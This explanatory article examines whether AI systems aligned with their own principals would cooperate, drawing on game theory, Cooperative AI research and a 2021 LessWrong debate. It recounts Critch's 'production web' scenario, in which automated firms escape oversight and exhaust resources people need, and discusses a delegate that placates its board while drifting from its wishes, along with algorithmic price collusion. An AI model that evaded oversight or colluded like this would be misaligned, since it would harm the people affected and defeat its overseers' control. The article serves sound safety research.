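# Does aligning each AI system with its own principal make the systems cooperate with one another?

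## Principals, delegates and what it means to cooperate

Companies, governments and private individuals increasingly delegate work to AI systems, such as answering mail, placing orders, setting prices or advising on military plans. As more of them do so, systems working for different people and organizations meet more often. Most AI safety research is about how to make a single system do what its principal, the person or organization it acts for, wants. Cooperative AI, a younger field, studies what happens between systems whose principals want different things. Researchers disagree about whether this field has a problem of its own to solve, because perhaps systems that served their principals reliably and were capable enough could settle their differences whenever someone asked them to.

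Suppose two AI assistants are negotiating the sale of a used printing press. One acts for a firm that would pay up to $100,000, the other for an owner who would accept anything above $60,000. Each assistant knows exactly what its employer wants and has no other aim. Any price between the two figures would leave both employers better off than no sale, but even these loyal assistants may fail to agree on one. The buyer's assistant may hold out for $70,000 while the seller's holds out for $90,000. Each has reason to doubt what the other says about its employer's limit, since a buyer gains by understating its limit and a seller by overstating it. Loyal assistants may also agree to hide part of the price from the tax office.

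### Serving a principal

Economists call the party that hands over a task the *principal* and the party that takes it on the *agent*. Computer scientists use "agent" more loosely, for almost any system that pursues goals, so *delegate* is a clearer word for an AI system acting for a principal. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that delegation is useful only if the principal leaves the delegate some discretion, because otherwise the delegate's extra skill, knowledge or time is wasted. But discretion also creates room for error. The principal has to work out what she wants and communicate it, the delegate has to turn it into actions, and any of these steps can fail. In one of their examples, a man tells his phone to "call Jon" at eleven at night, meaning his brother, but the phone calls his boss and wakes him up.

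Real delegates often have more than one principal. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists three kinds: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the models, and the people who use those products. It also ranks helpfulness to businesses and users below safety and ethics. The example of the two assistants selling the press is therefore idealised. It is useful because it rules out disloyalty, so any problems that remain must have another cause.

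Their loyalty is usually called *intent alignment*. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) called an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do"; in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property "intent alignment". The definition concerns only motive. Suppose the system believes that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. By Christiano's definition the system is aligned, because it is trying to get H what H wants, even though it is wrong about what that is. Knowing H better would make it a better assistant without making it any more aligned. Christiano concedes that the definition is imprecise, because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine and even less clear what "what H wants" means. Still, under this definition, an assistant that misjudges the other side and loses the sale of the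 printing press can be perfectly intent-aligned.

*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) uses a separate term, *capability robustness*, for the missing competence. A system is capability robust if it performs well on the objective that its behaviour reveals, even when deployed in conditions unlike those of its training. In Hubinger's scheme, intent alignment and capability robustness together give "impact alignment", meaning that the system takes no actions that humans would judge bad or dangerous. A reviewer of the post found the word "well" unclear. A well-meaning researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI would seem to be intent-aligned, and it is hard to say in what sense that researcher lacks capability robustness.

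"Capable" becomes harder to define when there is a second delegate. How well a negotiator does depends on what the other negotiator does, so there is no fixed standard of good performance that a developer could test for in isolation. Someone who says that aligned and capable delegates will cooperate may be counting skill at cooperation as part of being capable, which makes the claim true but uninformative. If "capable" means only that the delegate is good at research, planning and prediction, the claim is substantive and could be false.

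Korinek and Balwit distinguish *direct alignment*, where a system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how this affects other people, from *social alignment*, where its goals are consistent with those of society as a whole, including the welfare of everyone it affects. Their example is a recommendation system that maximises the time people spend on a social network and also increases political polarisation. If its developer is dismayed to discover this, direct alignment has failed. If he discovers it and leaves the same software running, with the same effects on the public, the system is doing what he wants and the failure is one of social alignment.

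Social alignment allows for some people to lose. Two corporations whose AI systems fight over market share harm each other, and most societies accept this because competition within the law tends to benefit consumers. Korinek and Balwit place Christiano's definition mainly under direct alignment, and the dispute over cooperation is also about direct alignment. The puzzle is that two directly aligned delegates can leave *their own principals* worse off than necessary. Nobody in the dispute expects a loyal delegate to protect strangers at its principal's expense.

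### Two small games

Game theory describes such situations with payoffs, numbers that stand for how much each party values an outcome. Suppose the two assistants have agreed on a price and must now act at the same moment, one sending the money and the other shipping the press, with no court to enforce the bargain. Each assistant cooperates if it sends what it promised and defects if it keeps it. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. The payoffs below come from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which set out a programme for the field. The first number in each cell is the buyer's payoff, and the second is the seller's.

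| | Seller cooperates | Seller defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Buyer defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If the seller's delegate cooperates, the buyer's delegate gets 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If the seller's delegate defects, the buyer's delegate gets −0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. The buyer's delegate therefore does better by defecting either way. The same reasoning holds for the seller's delegate, so both defect and both get 0.

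Mutual defection is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own strategy. A delegate that switched to cooperation alone would drop from 0 to −0.5. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either delegate could raise its payoff from 1 to 1.5 by defecting. But moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would raise both payoffs from 0 to 1. This is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Outcomes that allow no Pareto improvement are efficient, and together they make up the Pareto frontier.

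Making the delegates more loyal does not help the two principals in this game. A delegate that cares only about the buyer's payoff has every reason to defect, and a more capable one would just work this out sooner. Changing the game does help. Dafoe and colleagues note that the dilemma disappears if one player can commit to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player then gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. The commitment has to be credible, which means that the other side can verify it or has good reason to believe it. Repeated play can also sustain cooperation, because each side can punish defection in later rounds. Someone who expects capable delegates to cooperate can therefore accept the payoffs and still argue that such delegates would foresee mutual defection and make the commitment that prevents it.

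The quarrel over the price is closer to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. In the version that Dafoe and colleagues give, each driver gets 1 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If neither swerves, they crash and both get 0. Every outcome except the crash is efficient, so telling the drivers to look for Pareto improvements rules out the crash but doesn't settle which of the other three outcomes to choose. There are two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers a different one.

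Chicken has a third equilibrium, in which each driver swerves with probability one half. Swerving then yields an average of 0.75 (half of 1 plus half of 0.5), and driving straight also yields 0.75 (half of 1.5), so neither driver can do better by changing strategy alone. The drivers still crash one time in four, and both would do better on average by agreeing to swerve, which yields 1 each.

A *bargaining problem* is a situation with several efficient outcomes over which the parties' preferences conflict. The sale of the press is one, with $40,000 of gain to divide. At a price of $80,000 each side gains $20,000; at $70,000 the buyer gains $30,000 and the seller $10,000. Neither price is a Pareto improvement on the other. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give inconsistent demands in such problems as one possible cause of conflict. Economists since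 John Nash in 1950 have proposed principles for picking one outcome, but Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the idea that one can always identify the "right" equilibrium is contentious.

Talking may not help much either. The buyer's limit of $100,000 is *private information*, something relevant to the deal that one party knows and cannot or will not prove to the other. If the buyer's assistant announces the limit, the seller may ask for $99,000. Dafoe and colleagues observe that players may ignore what they hear when interests conflict and anyone can say anything without penalty.

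### What Cooperative AI aims at

Dafoe and colleagues define Cooperative AI as research that tries to help individuals, both human and machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare, taking their fundamental preferences as given. In this sense, parties cooperate when they reach an outcome that is better for all of them than another outcome they could have reached. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which a cooperative person is an obliging one.

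Dafoe and colleagues describe alignment as a "vertical" problem between a principal and its machine delegate, and cooperation as a "horizontal" one among several principals whose preferences all count. When alignment fully succeeds, a principal and its delegate want the same thing, so they can cooperate easily. Different principal-delegate pairs still need ways to bargain, communicate credibly, build trust and make commitments, and Dafoe and colleagues argue that alignment research gives these relatively little attention. They group the skills involved into understanding other parties, communicating with them and making commitments, and they add institutions, from driving conventions to courts, for cases where individual skills are not enough. *Cooperative capability* here means the ability to reach and keep mutually beneficial arrangements with parties whose aims differ, without changing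 anyone's aims.

One could remove the prisoner's dilemma by changing what the delegates value. If the buyer's delegate valued both sides' payoffs equally, it would add the two payoffs in each cell. Cooperating would then score 2 against 1 for defecting if the seller cooperates, and 1 against 0 if the seller defects, so the delegate would always cooperate. But it would no longer serve the buyer alone, and the buyer would get −0.5 whenever the delegate met an ordinary one. Few buyers would choose such a delegate. Hammond and colleagues list cooperative dispositions, such as a dislike of unequal outcomes, among the directions worth pursuing, and such traits have improved cooperation among learning systems in simulated dilemmas. But Hammond and colleagues also warn that remedies that depend on changing delegates' objectives are unlikely to help where self-interested private actors develop the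 delegates independently.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of AI systems according to the systems' objectives and whether it would be good for them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* is a failure among systems with the same goal. In an experiment for the report, the team trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. In simulated traffic, the two models shared the goal of letting an ambulance through but failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that better general capabilities will tend to fix this kind of failure. Parties with identical goals who can talk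 have no motive to mislead each other, so one can announce a plan and the other can follow it.

Hammond and colleagues use *conflict* broadly, for any outcome off the Pareto frontier among parties whose goals partly differ. The term covers wars, lawsuits and overfished lakes, and would also cover the sale of the press that never happened. They are much less confident that capability helps in these cases. The parties' aims remain in tension however clever the delegates become, and greater capability may even make the outcome worse, for instance by removing technical or legal obstacles that used to keep selfish behaviour in check. On the other hand, they note that AI could reduce conflict by searching a wider range of possible settlements, monitoring agreements or mediating. They also state flatly that aligning systems with different actors is insufficient to prevent conflict if the actors'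 interests diverge. The prisoner's dilemma is enough to establish that logically, but it doesn't show how often highly capable delegates would fail to find a way out of one.

*Collusion* is cooperation that somebody has good reason not to want. Petrol stations in Germany began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised margins over regional wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors. The sellers gained at drivers' expense. Dafoe and colleagues had already listed such cases as a downside of their own programme, since bidders in an auction can cooperate against the auctioneer, and criminals against everybody else. A delegate that is better at cooperating is more useful to its principal and to whoever it makes deals with, but people outside the deal may end up better or worse off. The scheme to hide part of the price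 of the press from the tax office, for example, would have been a Pareto improvement for buyer and seller at the tax office's expense.

The *sufficiency claim* is that intent-aligned and generally capable delegates would cooperate whenever their principals stand to gain, without any separate work on cooperation. This claim was at issue in a 2021 dispute over an imagined economy of aligned companies. The *orthogonality objection* is that having either strategic competence or good values does not guarantee having the other. The objection also has a formal version, in which two cars choose between two roads.

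## The 2021 dispute over an economy run by aligned companies

On 31 March 2021, Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on the forum LessWrong. The post tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person, company or machine causes it. The best known is about companies that automate themselves. Several alignment researchers replied in the comments that these companies were not aligned at all, and that well-aligned ones would have found a way to avoid extinction. Their replies contain most of the arguments for the sufficiency claim.

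### The production web

In the story, software companies begin selling "management assistants", programs that read a firm's accounts, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that automate their management close deals faster and the rest fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at every level, sometimes including the chief executive. Mostly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. One firm develops an assistant that can do software engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Critch calls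 this network of companies, which can run without any outside input, the *production web*.

For a while people benefit. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, and because antitrust policy is based on consumer welfare, it is hard to argue in court that the companies are harming anyone. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and switch to digital currencies, so regulators no longer have bank records to follow. Worried board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everybody agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the plants are too well defended, and too many people depend on them, for anyone to shut them down. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

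Critch tells the story four times with different details to show that the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, regulators demand detailed reports, and countries with strict rules have to loosen them or fall behind countries without. In the fastest version, automated organisations trading in a new digital currency take over within a couple of years. Critch calls a process *robust* and *agent-agnostic* if it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. In the production web, the robust process is competitive pressure to produce.

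Critch proposes two remedies. One is to ensure that every system involved has strong preferences against pushing humans aside. The other is to reduce the pressure and give companies more cooperative ways of dealing with one another. He considers both valuable and arguably necessary, but thinks technical researchers working on extinction risk have neglected the second.

### Were the companies aligned?

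Critch loosely describes each company's objective as maximising production. It is hard to see who would want a company to do that. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, replied that the failures looked to her like ordinary misalignment, since the management software was not serving its owners. She accepted that aligned systems might interact in a way that left all their users worse off, but she did not see this in Critch's scenarios.

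Christiano, who had defined intent alignment, argued the objection in detail. He pointed out that shareholders want to benefit from their companies but also need oxygen to breathe. He could not see how the aim of benefiting shareholders would disappear from a firm in which every machine had that aim. An aligned firm would also automate, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as it could, but its owners would decide what to do with the proceeds. An aligned chief executive who saw a catastrophe coming would explain it to the board. If oxygen ran short, aligned systems would work as hard to secure it as they do to secure electricity. He concluded that the machines in the story could serve their principals much better, and that they know this but don't care.

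Christiano's argument does not require the companies to agree on anything, because in his account an aligned firm looks after its owners whatever its competitors do. He was therefore denying that the production web is mainly a bargaining problem. This position is narrower than the sufficiency claim, since someone could hold it and still expect aligned delegates to bargain badly elsewhere.

Another commenter doubted that firms serve their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where a shareholder lives, or by ruining another company the same person has invested in. A delegate that maximised share value would then harm the people who own the shares. This is a fair warning about who the principal is and what the delegate has been told to pursue, but it doesn't answer Christiano, because it is another example of misalignment.

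Critch answered by describing how a loyal system might get into this position. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors correct its course. These "alignment check-ins" keep it closer to what they want, but they take time and make the company sluggish. So the board tells the system to decide more and more on its own. The system may warn that its decisions will match the directors' wishes less well, and the directors tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement to stop, and Critch points to antitrust law as one obstacle. Nobody in this account disobeys an instruction. The boards are in a many-player prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by dropping its check-ins whatever the others do, but all would prefer that everyone kept them.

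Christiano was not persuaded that such a system counts as aligned. He saw a delegate that keeps its board happy day to day while drifting away from what the directors really want as a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. In his view, a system that behaves well only when someone can check is misaligned. But he added in brackets that he "definitely" agreed that an aligned system "isn't automatically successful at bargaining". This concession matters more for the wider question than anything else he wrote in the thread, because the sufficiency claim requires aligned systems to succeed at bargaining, or at least to become good at it when asked.

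Part of the disagreement was about the word "aligned". Christiano described systems as either aligned or misaligned, whereas Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree, which research can increase but never make perfect. Critch thought it unsafe to round numbers close to 1 up to 1, and gave the example of raising 0.9999 to the power of a million, which yields about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, or effectively zero. If a system made a million decisions, each with an independent 0.9999 chance of being acceptable, and one bad decision were enough for disaster, the system would almost certainly fail. Real decisions are not independent and not every bad one is fatal, so the calculation only illustrates the worry. Christiano was happy to talk in degrees, but replied that the scenario is dangerous exactly to the extent that its systems are misaligned.

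Both men can be right about the check-ins. A delegate that reliably pursued the directors' interests would need few of them, so a board would lose little by giving them up. Check-ins matter because alignment is imperfect, and boards abandon them because they are slow and competitors won't wait. The story depends on both imperfect alignment and a failed bargain, and another reader of the thread observed that it stops being plausible if either problem is much reduced. It is less clear how imperfect the alignment has to be. A third commenter suggested that this depends on how much work a check-in takes. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned. If each one took a large share of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better.

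They also disagreed about what new researchers should work on. Christiano thought boards would sacrifice less alignment if it were cheaper and better. Critch agreed that they would be less tempted to trade it away, but he expected technology companies to pay for alignment anyway, because they want their products to follow instructions. He therefore wanted new researchers to study bargaining. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment and that early work would matter more. He added that companies might settle for systems that merely passed their audits and kept the board happy. Critch's own view gives some support to this last point. He expected companies to release systems once they were reliable enough to give their owners a competitive advantage, which is a lower bar than being reliable enough for an economy that keeps people alive.

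### What it costs to keep caring about people

Critch also argued that competition changes what principals ask for. Even if each delegate does as it is told, firms and countries that care about little except growth may outcompete the others or lead them to imitate the growth-focused ones. Whether this happens depends on how large an advantage the growth-focused ones have.

Christiano thought that keeping people safe and comfortable would put an aligned firm at only a tiny disadvantage. Suppose that most of the economy saves and reinvests 99% of its income, while one person saves 95% and spends the rest on living well. Christiano estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. In a simple model where wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction saved, the share falls by only about a third, which strengthens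 his case. Either way, the person ends up thousands of times richer in absolute terms. Protecting people and keeping them comfortable would take a small part of such an economy, so an aligned firm could afford it and still compete.

Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is small but thought the early advantage of ignoring them might not be. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares more about efficient business grows within A and makes A more productive. A begins to threaten B, so B lets a similar subculture grow. Each step is too small to alarm the leaders into meeting and agreeing on limits. In this version the machines serve the members of the subculture, but the people in charge have stopped caring about human survival.

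Christiano asked why the subculture would win, given that people who care about human flourishing can also invest for the future. Critch replied that the easiest way for those people to gain influence would often be to copy the subculture's companies or invest in them, and that these companies could coordinate well because they shared the same goal. Christiano countered that if an American widget maker gave its know-how to Chinese rivals, it would lose money and shrink, so competition should select against such generosity. He added that to share anything, the firms would have to solve the same bargaining problem as everyone else. Critch answered that two automated monopolies might well agree to charge each other less if both gained by it. The exchange ended without agreement.

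The scenario seems to need machines that bargain well over production and badly over everything else. Another commenter raised this difficulty and suggested that the systems might be able to bargain only over the parts of their aims that are simple to measure. Critch had similarly said that bargains succeed on simple objectives, such as production, and fail on complex ones, such as safeguarding human values. This makes some sense, because two companies can check whether a thousand tonnes of steel have arrived, but would find it much harder to write, let alone enforce, a contract to safeguard human values. Still, Critch gave no worked example in which this uneven bargaining leads to ruin, though Christiano had asked for one several times.

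### Asking the delegates to solve it

Kosoy also made a general argument. She took Critch to mean that aligning a system makes it somewhat less capable, so competition pushes uncooperative systems to give up alignment, whereas systems designed to be cooperative could make deals to keep it. She thought this had merit but left out a possibility. Once people know how to align one system with one user, they can ask the first such system, even an uncooperative one, to design cooperative AI. She also argued that uncooperative systems have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they think there is even a small chance that others will do the same.

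The prisoner's dilemma between the two delegates negotiating the sale of the press illustrates the second point. Suppose the buyer's delegate rewrites itself to cooperate with any delegate that has visibly made the same change and to defect against all others. If the seller's delegate has not changed, both defect and the buyer gets 0, as before. If it has, both cooperate and the buyer gets 1. If the probability that the seller's delegate has changed is *p*, the rewrite raises the buyer's payoff by *p* on average, so it is worthwhile whenever making it lowers that payoff by less than *p*.

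The reasoning depends on each delegate being able to see how the other has changed. If they cannot, a buyer's delegate that changes has to cooperate without knowing whether the other will. It gets 1 if the other cooperates, which happens with probability *p*, and −0.5 otherwise. An unchanged delegate would get 1.5 and 0 in the same two cases, so staying unchanged is better by 0.5 whatever *p* is. The incentive Kosoy describes therefore exists only where the delegates can verify each other's changes. She called it "plausible" that cooperation reduces to aligning single systems, and said more research was definitely needed.

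Another commenter applied the same idea to the companies. One automated chief executive, or more likely several reasoning along similar lines, could tell its board where the race was heading, propose a way to slow it, and then take the proposal to the other companies. Critch wanted people to invest in bargaining methods now, and this commenter asked why fairly well-aligned systems would not develop those methods themselves. The comment is probably the thread's plainest statement of the sufficiency claim.

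Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term consequences of AI, based his argument on governments rather than company boards. If alignment works well enough that a government's own AI will not lie to it about a coming extermination, he argued, then superintelligent advisers will tell the leaders of the major powers that unregulated AI would kill them and everyone else. These leaders already regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. The major powers are few enough to make bargaining feasible, and rich enough to accept a large cost for safety and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman noted that in 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together had an annual output of more than $40 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion. He acknowledged that this could change if AI let small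 firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

Critch asked Shulman how confident he was. Critch put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures gradually giving up control over their technology this century until humanity died out, and at most about 3% on a takeover by a single power. Shulman did not give a number. He conceded that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He found it very hard to imagine companies competing their way to extinction without an extreme failure of alignment in both firms and governments. He responded similarly to a "flash war" scenario between military systems, saying that advisers clever enough to be trusted with weapons ought to forecast the disaster.

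Others have also made Shulman's argument. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* reasoned that every major participant in a future AI race will have superhuman advice, and that an obedient system that foresees disaster and doesn't warn of it is badly designed. The argument is strongest when the threatened outcome is the worst possible one for everyone, because a forecast is then enough to give all sides the same aim. It is weaker for ordinary bargains. If an adviser told two drivers in a game of Chicken that they would crash one time in four, each would still want the other to swerve.

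### The argument in six conditions

Nobody in the thread set the argument out in full. Assembled from its parts, the sufficiency claim says that aligned and capable delegates will cooperate because the following conditions hold, or can be made to hold by asking the delegates:

1. Some available outcome is better for all the principals than what they would get without an agreement.
2. Every side's delegate is faithful, that is, intent-aligned.
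3. The delegates are competent at cooperation in particular, as well as at research, planning and prediction.
4. The delegates can make their agreements credible.
5. The parties can settle on one of several good outcomes, even though they prefer different ones.
6. Someone puts the question to the delegates before anybody takes an irreversible step.

If all six conditions hold, each delegate wants a better outcome because its principal does, and nothing prevents the delegates from reaching one. The claim starts from conditions 1 and 2 and holds that general capability supplies the other four. Cooperation can sometimes survive without one of them. For instance, repeated play can keep two parties to a bargain that neither could bind itself to. But if a condition is missing, there is no assurance that aligned and capable delegates will cooperate.

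Shulman relied most heavily on condition 1, since hardly any leader gains from human extinction. The condition fails if a government would rather gamble on winning the race than accept a shared limit, as he admitted might happen, or if the members of Critch's business-minded subculture get what they want from the world they are creating. But both failures would come from what the principals themselves want, which the sufficiency claim was never meant to cover. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) make a similar distinction in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, which is about *unendorsed conflict*, meaning conflict that results from decisions none of the principals would endorse after reflection. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across all kinds of tasks.) A war that a government deliberately starts, knowing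 the consequences, is a problem for politics more than for the design of AI.

Christiano's whole reading of the production web depended on Condition 2, as did Kosoy's first objection. Critch accepted the condition only gradually, and argued that competition erodes it. It is also demanding, because it has to hold for *every* side. Kosoy herself suspected that aligned systems would need a significant head start over unaligned ones, because safety would put them at a competitive disadvantage. Shulman's argument required aligned advisers mainly in the few governments strong enough to restrain everyone else, so it still works if some delegates in small firms are disloyal.

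Critch and Christiano both denied that condition 3 follows from condition 2. The commenter who had noticed the lopsided bargaining defended condition 3 with a different argument. If a system plans by predicting what people would approve of, its strategic behaviour draws on the same general ability as everything else it does, so its bargaining skill should rise with its general capability. The commenter added that systems that bargained badly would also be bad at acquiring resources, and so less likely to become powerful. Kosoy's argument did not require much bargaining skill at the start, because her uncooperative AI only needs to be good enough at research to design a cooperative one. Shulman likewise expected smart aligned systems to do the technical research on interactions between AI systems themselves, though whether people can leave that work to AI now is a separate practical question.

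*Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (Google DeepMind, 2026) disputes that capability brings cooperation. Developers mostly train a system to solve problems alone, as though the world were a fixed source of feedback. Once they release it, people and other systems adjust to it, so the world it acts in is no longer the one it learned from. According to the paper, more optimisation of the same kind does not close this gap, because cooperation involves choosing an equilibrium together with others. This is a good objection to assuming condition 3. It is weaker against Kosoy, who assumed only that someone could ask the first aligned system to help build a cooperative one, not that the first would itself be cooperative.

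For condition 4, Kosoy needed delegates that can verify one another's changes, and Shulman relied on governments with the power to enforce their agreements. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AI systems, describes how advanced systems might make credible commitments better than people can. One system could let the other side inspect copies of it until that side was satisfied about its commitments. Or two systems could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But the Center also lists strategic pressure early in the development of such systems as a reason they might still end up in conflict. A government that fears an attack next month may not want to give its rival a copy of its military planner. Critch thought technology could improve credibility, and cited smart contracts, agreements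 that a computer program carries out automatically, as a technical idea that has already changed how people cooperate.

Condition 5 got the least attention in the thread, although Critch's boards would face it immediately. Suppose they all want to bring back check-ins. A company in the lead would like everyone to slow down by the same amount, which preserves its lead, while a company behind would like the leader to slow down more. Either arrangement would be better than racing, but the boards could keep racing while they argued about which to adopt. Shulman could pass over this because the terms of an agreement hardly matter compared with extinction. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, also from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that bargaining problems might persist even between aligned superintelligent systems. It proposes that developers deal with these problems in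 advance, by building systems that are compatible with one another or a single joint system.

Critch's argument is strongest on condition 6. In his story, each board gradually gives up oversight for reasons that make sense at the time, without ever deciding to hand over the economy. By the time anyone asks for a general agreement, the factories can defend themselves. Kosoy's plan requires someone to ask for cooperative AI before uncooperative systems have made irreversible commitments, and Shulman's requires the advisers' warnings to arrive while governments can still act on them. Shulman also remarked that the more important coordination problems seem to come earlier, among the people developing AI. If so, the hardest bargaining has to happen before aligned superintelligent advisers exist to help with it.

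## Two cars choosing between two roads

People in the 2021 thread meant different things by "aligned" and "capable", and much of their argument was about definitions. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) defines numerical measures of alignment and capability, then calculates how much principals can lose when any of these measures is too low.

In a *delegation game*, as the paper defines it, several principals each hand a decision to their own delegate, and the delegates' choices together determine what everyone gets. The game has two sets of payoffs, one for the delegates and one for the principals. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between an autobahn, road A, and a beachfront road, road B. Road A is worth 6 to a car and road B is worth 2. If both cars take the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on road A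 or by 2 on road B.

| Cars' payoffs | Second car takes A | Second car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **First car takes A** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car takes B** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

If the second car takes road A, the first gets 3 on A and 2 on B. If the second takes B, the first gets 6 on A and 0 on B. The first car therefore does better on A whatever the second does, and the same is true for the second car. Both take A and get 3 each, which is the only Nash equilibrium.

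If the cars had split up, they would have got 8 between them. Splitting up is not a Pareto improvement on a single trip, because the car on the beachfront gets 2 instead of 3. But if the cars took turns on the autobahn, or tossed a coin for it each morning, both would average 4. Each day, the car on the beachfront could still gain 1 by joining the other on the autobahn, so they need some way to hold each other to the arrangement.

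The passengers have payoffs of their own:

| Passengers' payoffs | Second car takes A | Second car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **First car takes A** | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **First car takes B** | 4, 6 | 3, 0 |

The first passenger prefers the beachfront and the second prefers the autobahn. If each takes the road they prefer, they get their best possible results, 4 and 6. If both cars take the autobahn, they get only 2 and 3. Whatever the other car does, the beachfront is never worse for the first passenger and the autobahn is never worse for the second, so cars that cared only about their passengers could have found the best outcome without negotiating. The bad outcome in this example therefore comes mostly from the first car, which favors the autobahn even though its passenger prefers the beachfront. A supporter of the sufficiency claim could use the same example, and Sourbut and colleagues need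 a different game to show loyal delegates doing badly.

### Four measures

The paper has four measures, each running from 0 to 1. Two concern a single delegate and two concern the group.

*Individual alignment* (IA) is how closely a delegate's preferences match its principal's. Doubling all of someone's payoffs, or adding ten to each, leaves their preferences unchanged, so Sourbut and colleagues standardise each list of payoffs before comparing them. They subtract a central value from each payoff, then divide by the overall size of what is left. If *d* is the distance between the two standardised lists, then IA = 1 − *d*/2. IA is 1 when the preferences are identical (*d* = 0) and 0 when they are opposite (*d* = 2).

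Take the first car. Its payoffs, reading along the rows of the table, are 3, 6, 2 and 0. Subtracting the midpoint, 3, and dividing by the largest remaining number, also 3, gives 0, 1, −1/3 and −1. The same steps turn its passenger's payoffs into −1, 0, 1 and 0. The two lists differ most where the first car has the beachfront to itself, by 4/3, so the car's IA is 1/3. The second car's is 5/6. (Using the largest difference as the distance keeps the arithmetic simple. For their experiments they use ordinary straight-line distance, which has better mathematical properties.)

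IA is stricter than Christiano's intent alignment, which allows honest mistakes about what the principal wants. If a car wrongly thought its passenger preferred the autobahn, its choices would reveal preferences different from hers, and its IA would be below 1.

*Individual capability* (IC) is how well a delegate responds to what the others are doing, whatever its objective. It equals 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is the share of the attainable payoff range that the delegate misses. If the other car is on the autobahn, a car can average anything from 2 to 3, depending on how often it takes each road, and one that averages 2.9 has an IC of 0.9.

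*Collective alignment* (CA) measures how similar the delegates' preferences are to one another. It compares each delegate's standardised payoffs with those of an imaginary delegate that wants only to raise the group's total, and gives more weight to delegates with stronger preferences. CA is 1/3 for the two cars. They agree that sharing the beachfront is the worst outcome, but they can't both have the autobahn to themselves.

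*Collective capability* (CC) is how far the delegates get beyond what selfish play would give them. If each delegate responds perfectly to the others, the group's average payoff is at least

V(equilibrium) + CC × [V(best) − V(equilibrium)],

where V(equilibrium) is the average payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium and V(best) is the highest average available. For the cars this is 3 + CC × (4 − 3). Cars that both take the autobahn every day have a CC of 0, and cars that take turns have a CC of 1. It makes no difference how they manage it, whether by commitments, conversation, norms or institutions. This is the nearest thing in the model to cooperative capability.

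When AI systems are not aligned with their principals, it is uncertain how much the principals benefit from the systems' cooperation. Suppose the two cars get halfway to full cooperation, with an average payoff of 3.5. Their passengers' average payoff could be as low as 2.75 or as high as about 4.56, out of a possible 5, depending on how often each car takes each road.

### How loyal delegates lose almost everything

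Lemma 2 of the paper is about delegates with perfect individual alignment and perfect individual capability. It says that, even so, their principals can lose almost all the welfare at stake, in a game with just one equilibrium. The proof is a prisoner's dilemma. On a convenient scale, the payoffs might be:

| | Second delegate cooperates | Second delegate defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First delegate cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.01, 1.01 |
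| **First delegate defects** | 1.01, −0.01 | 0, 0 |

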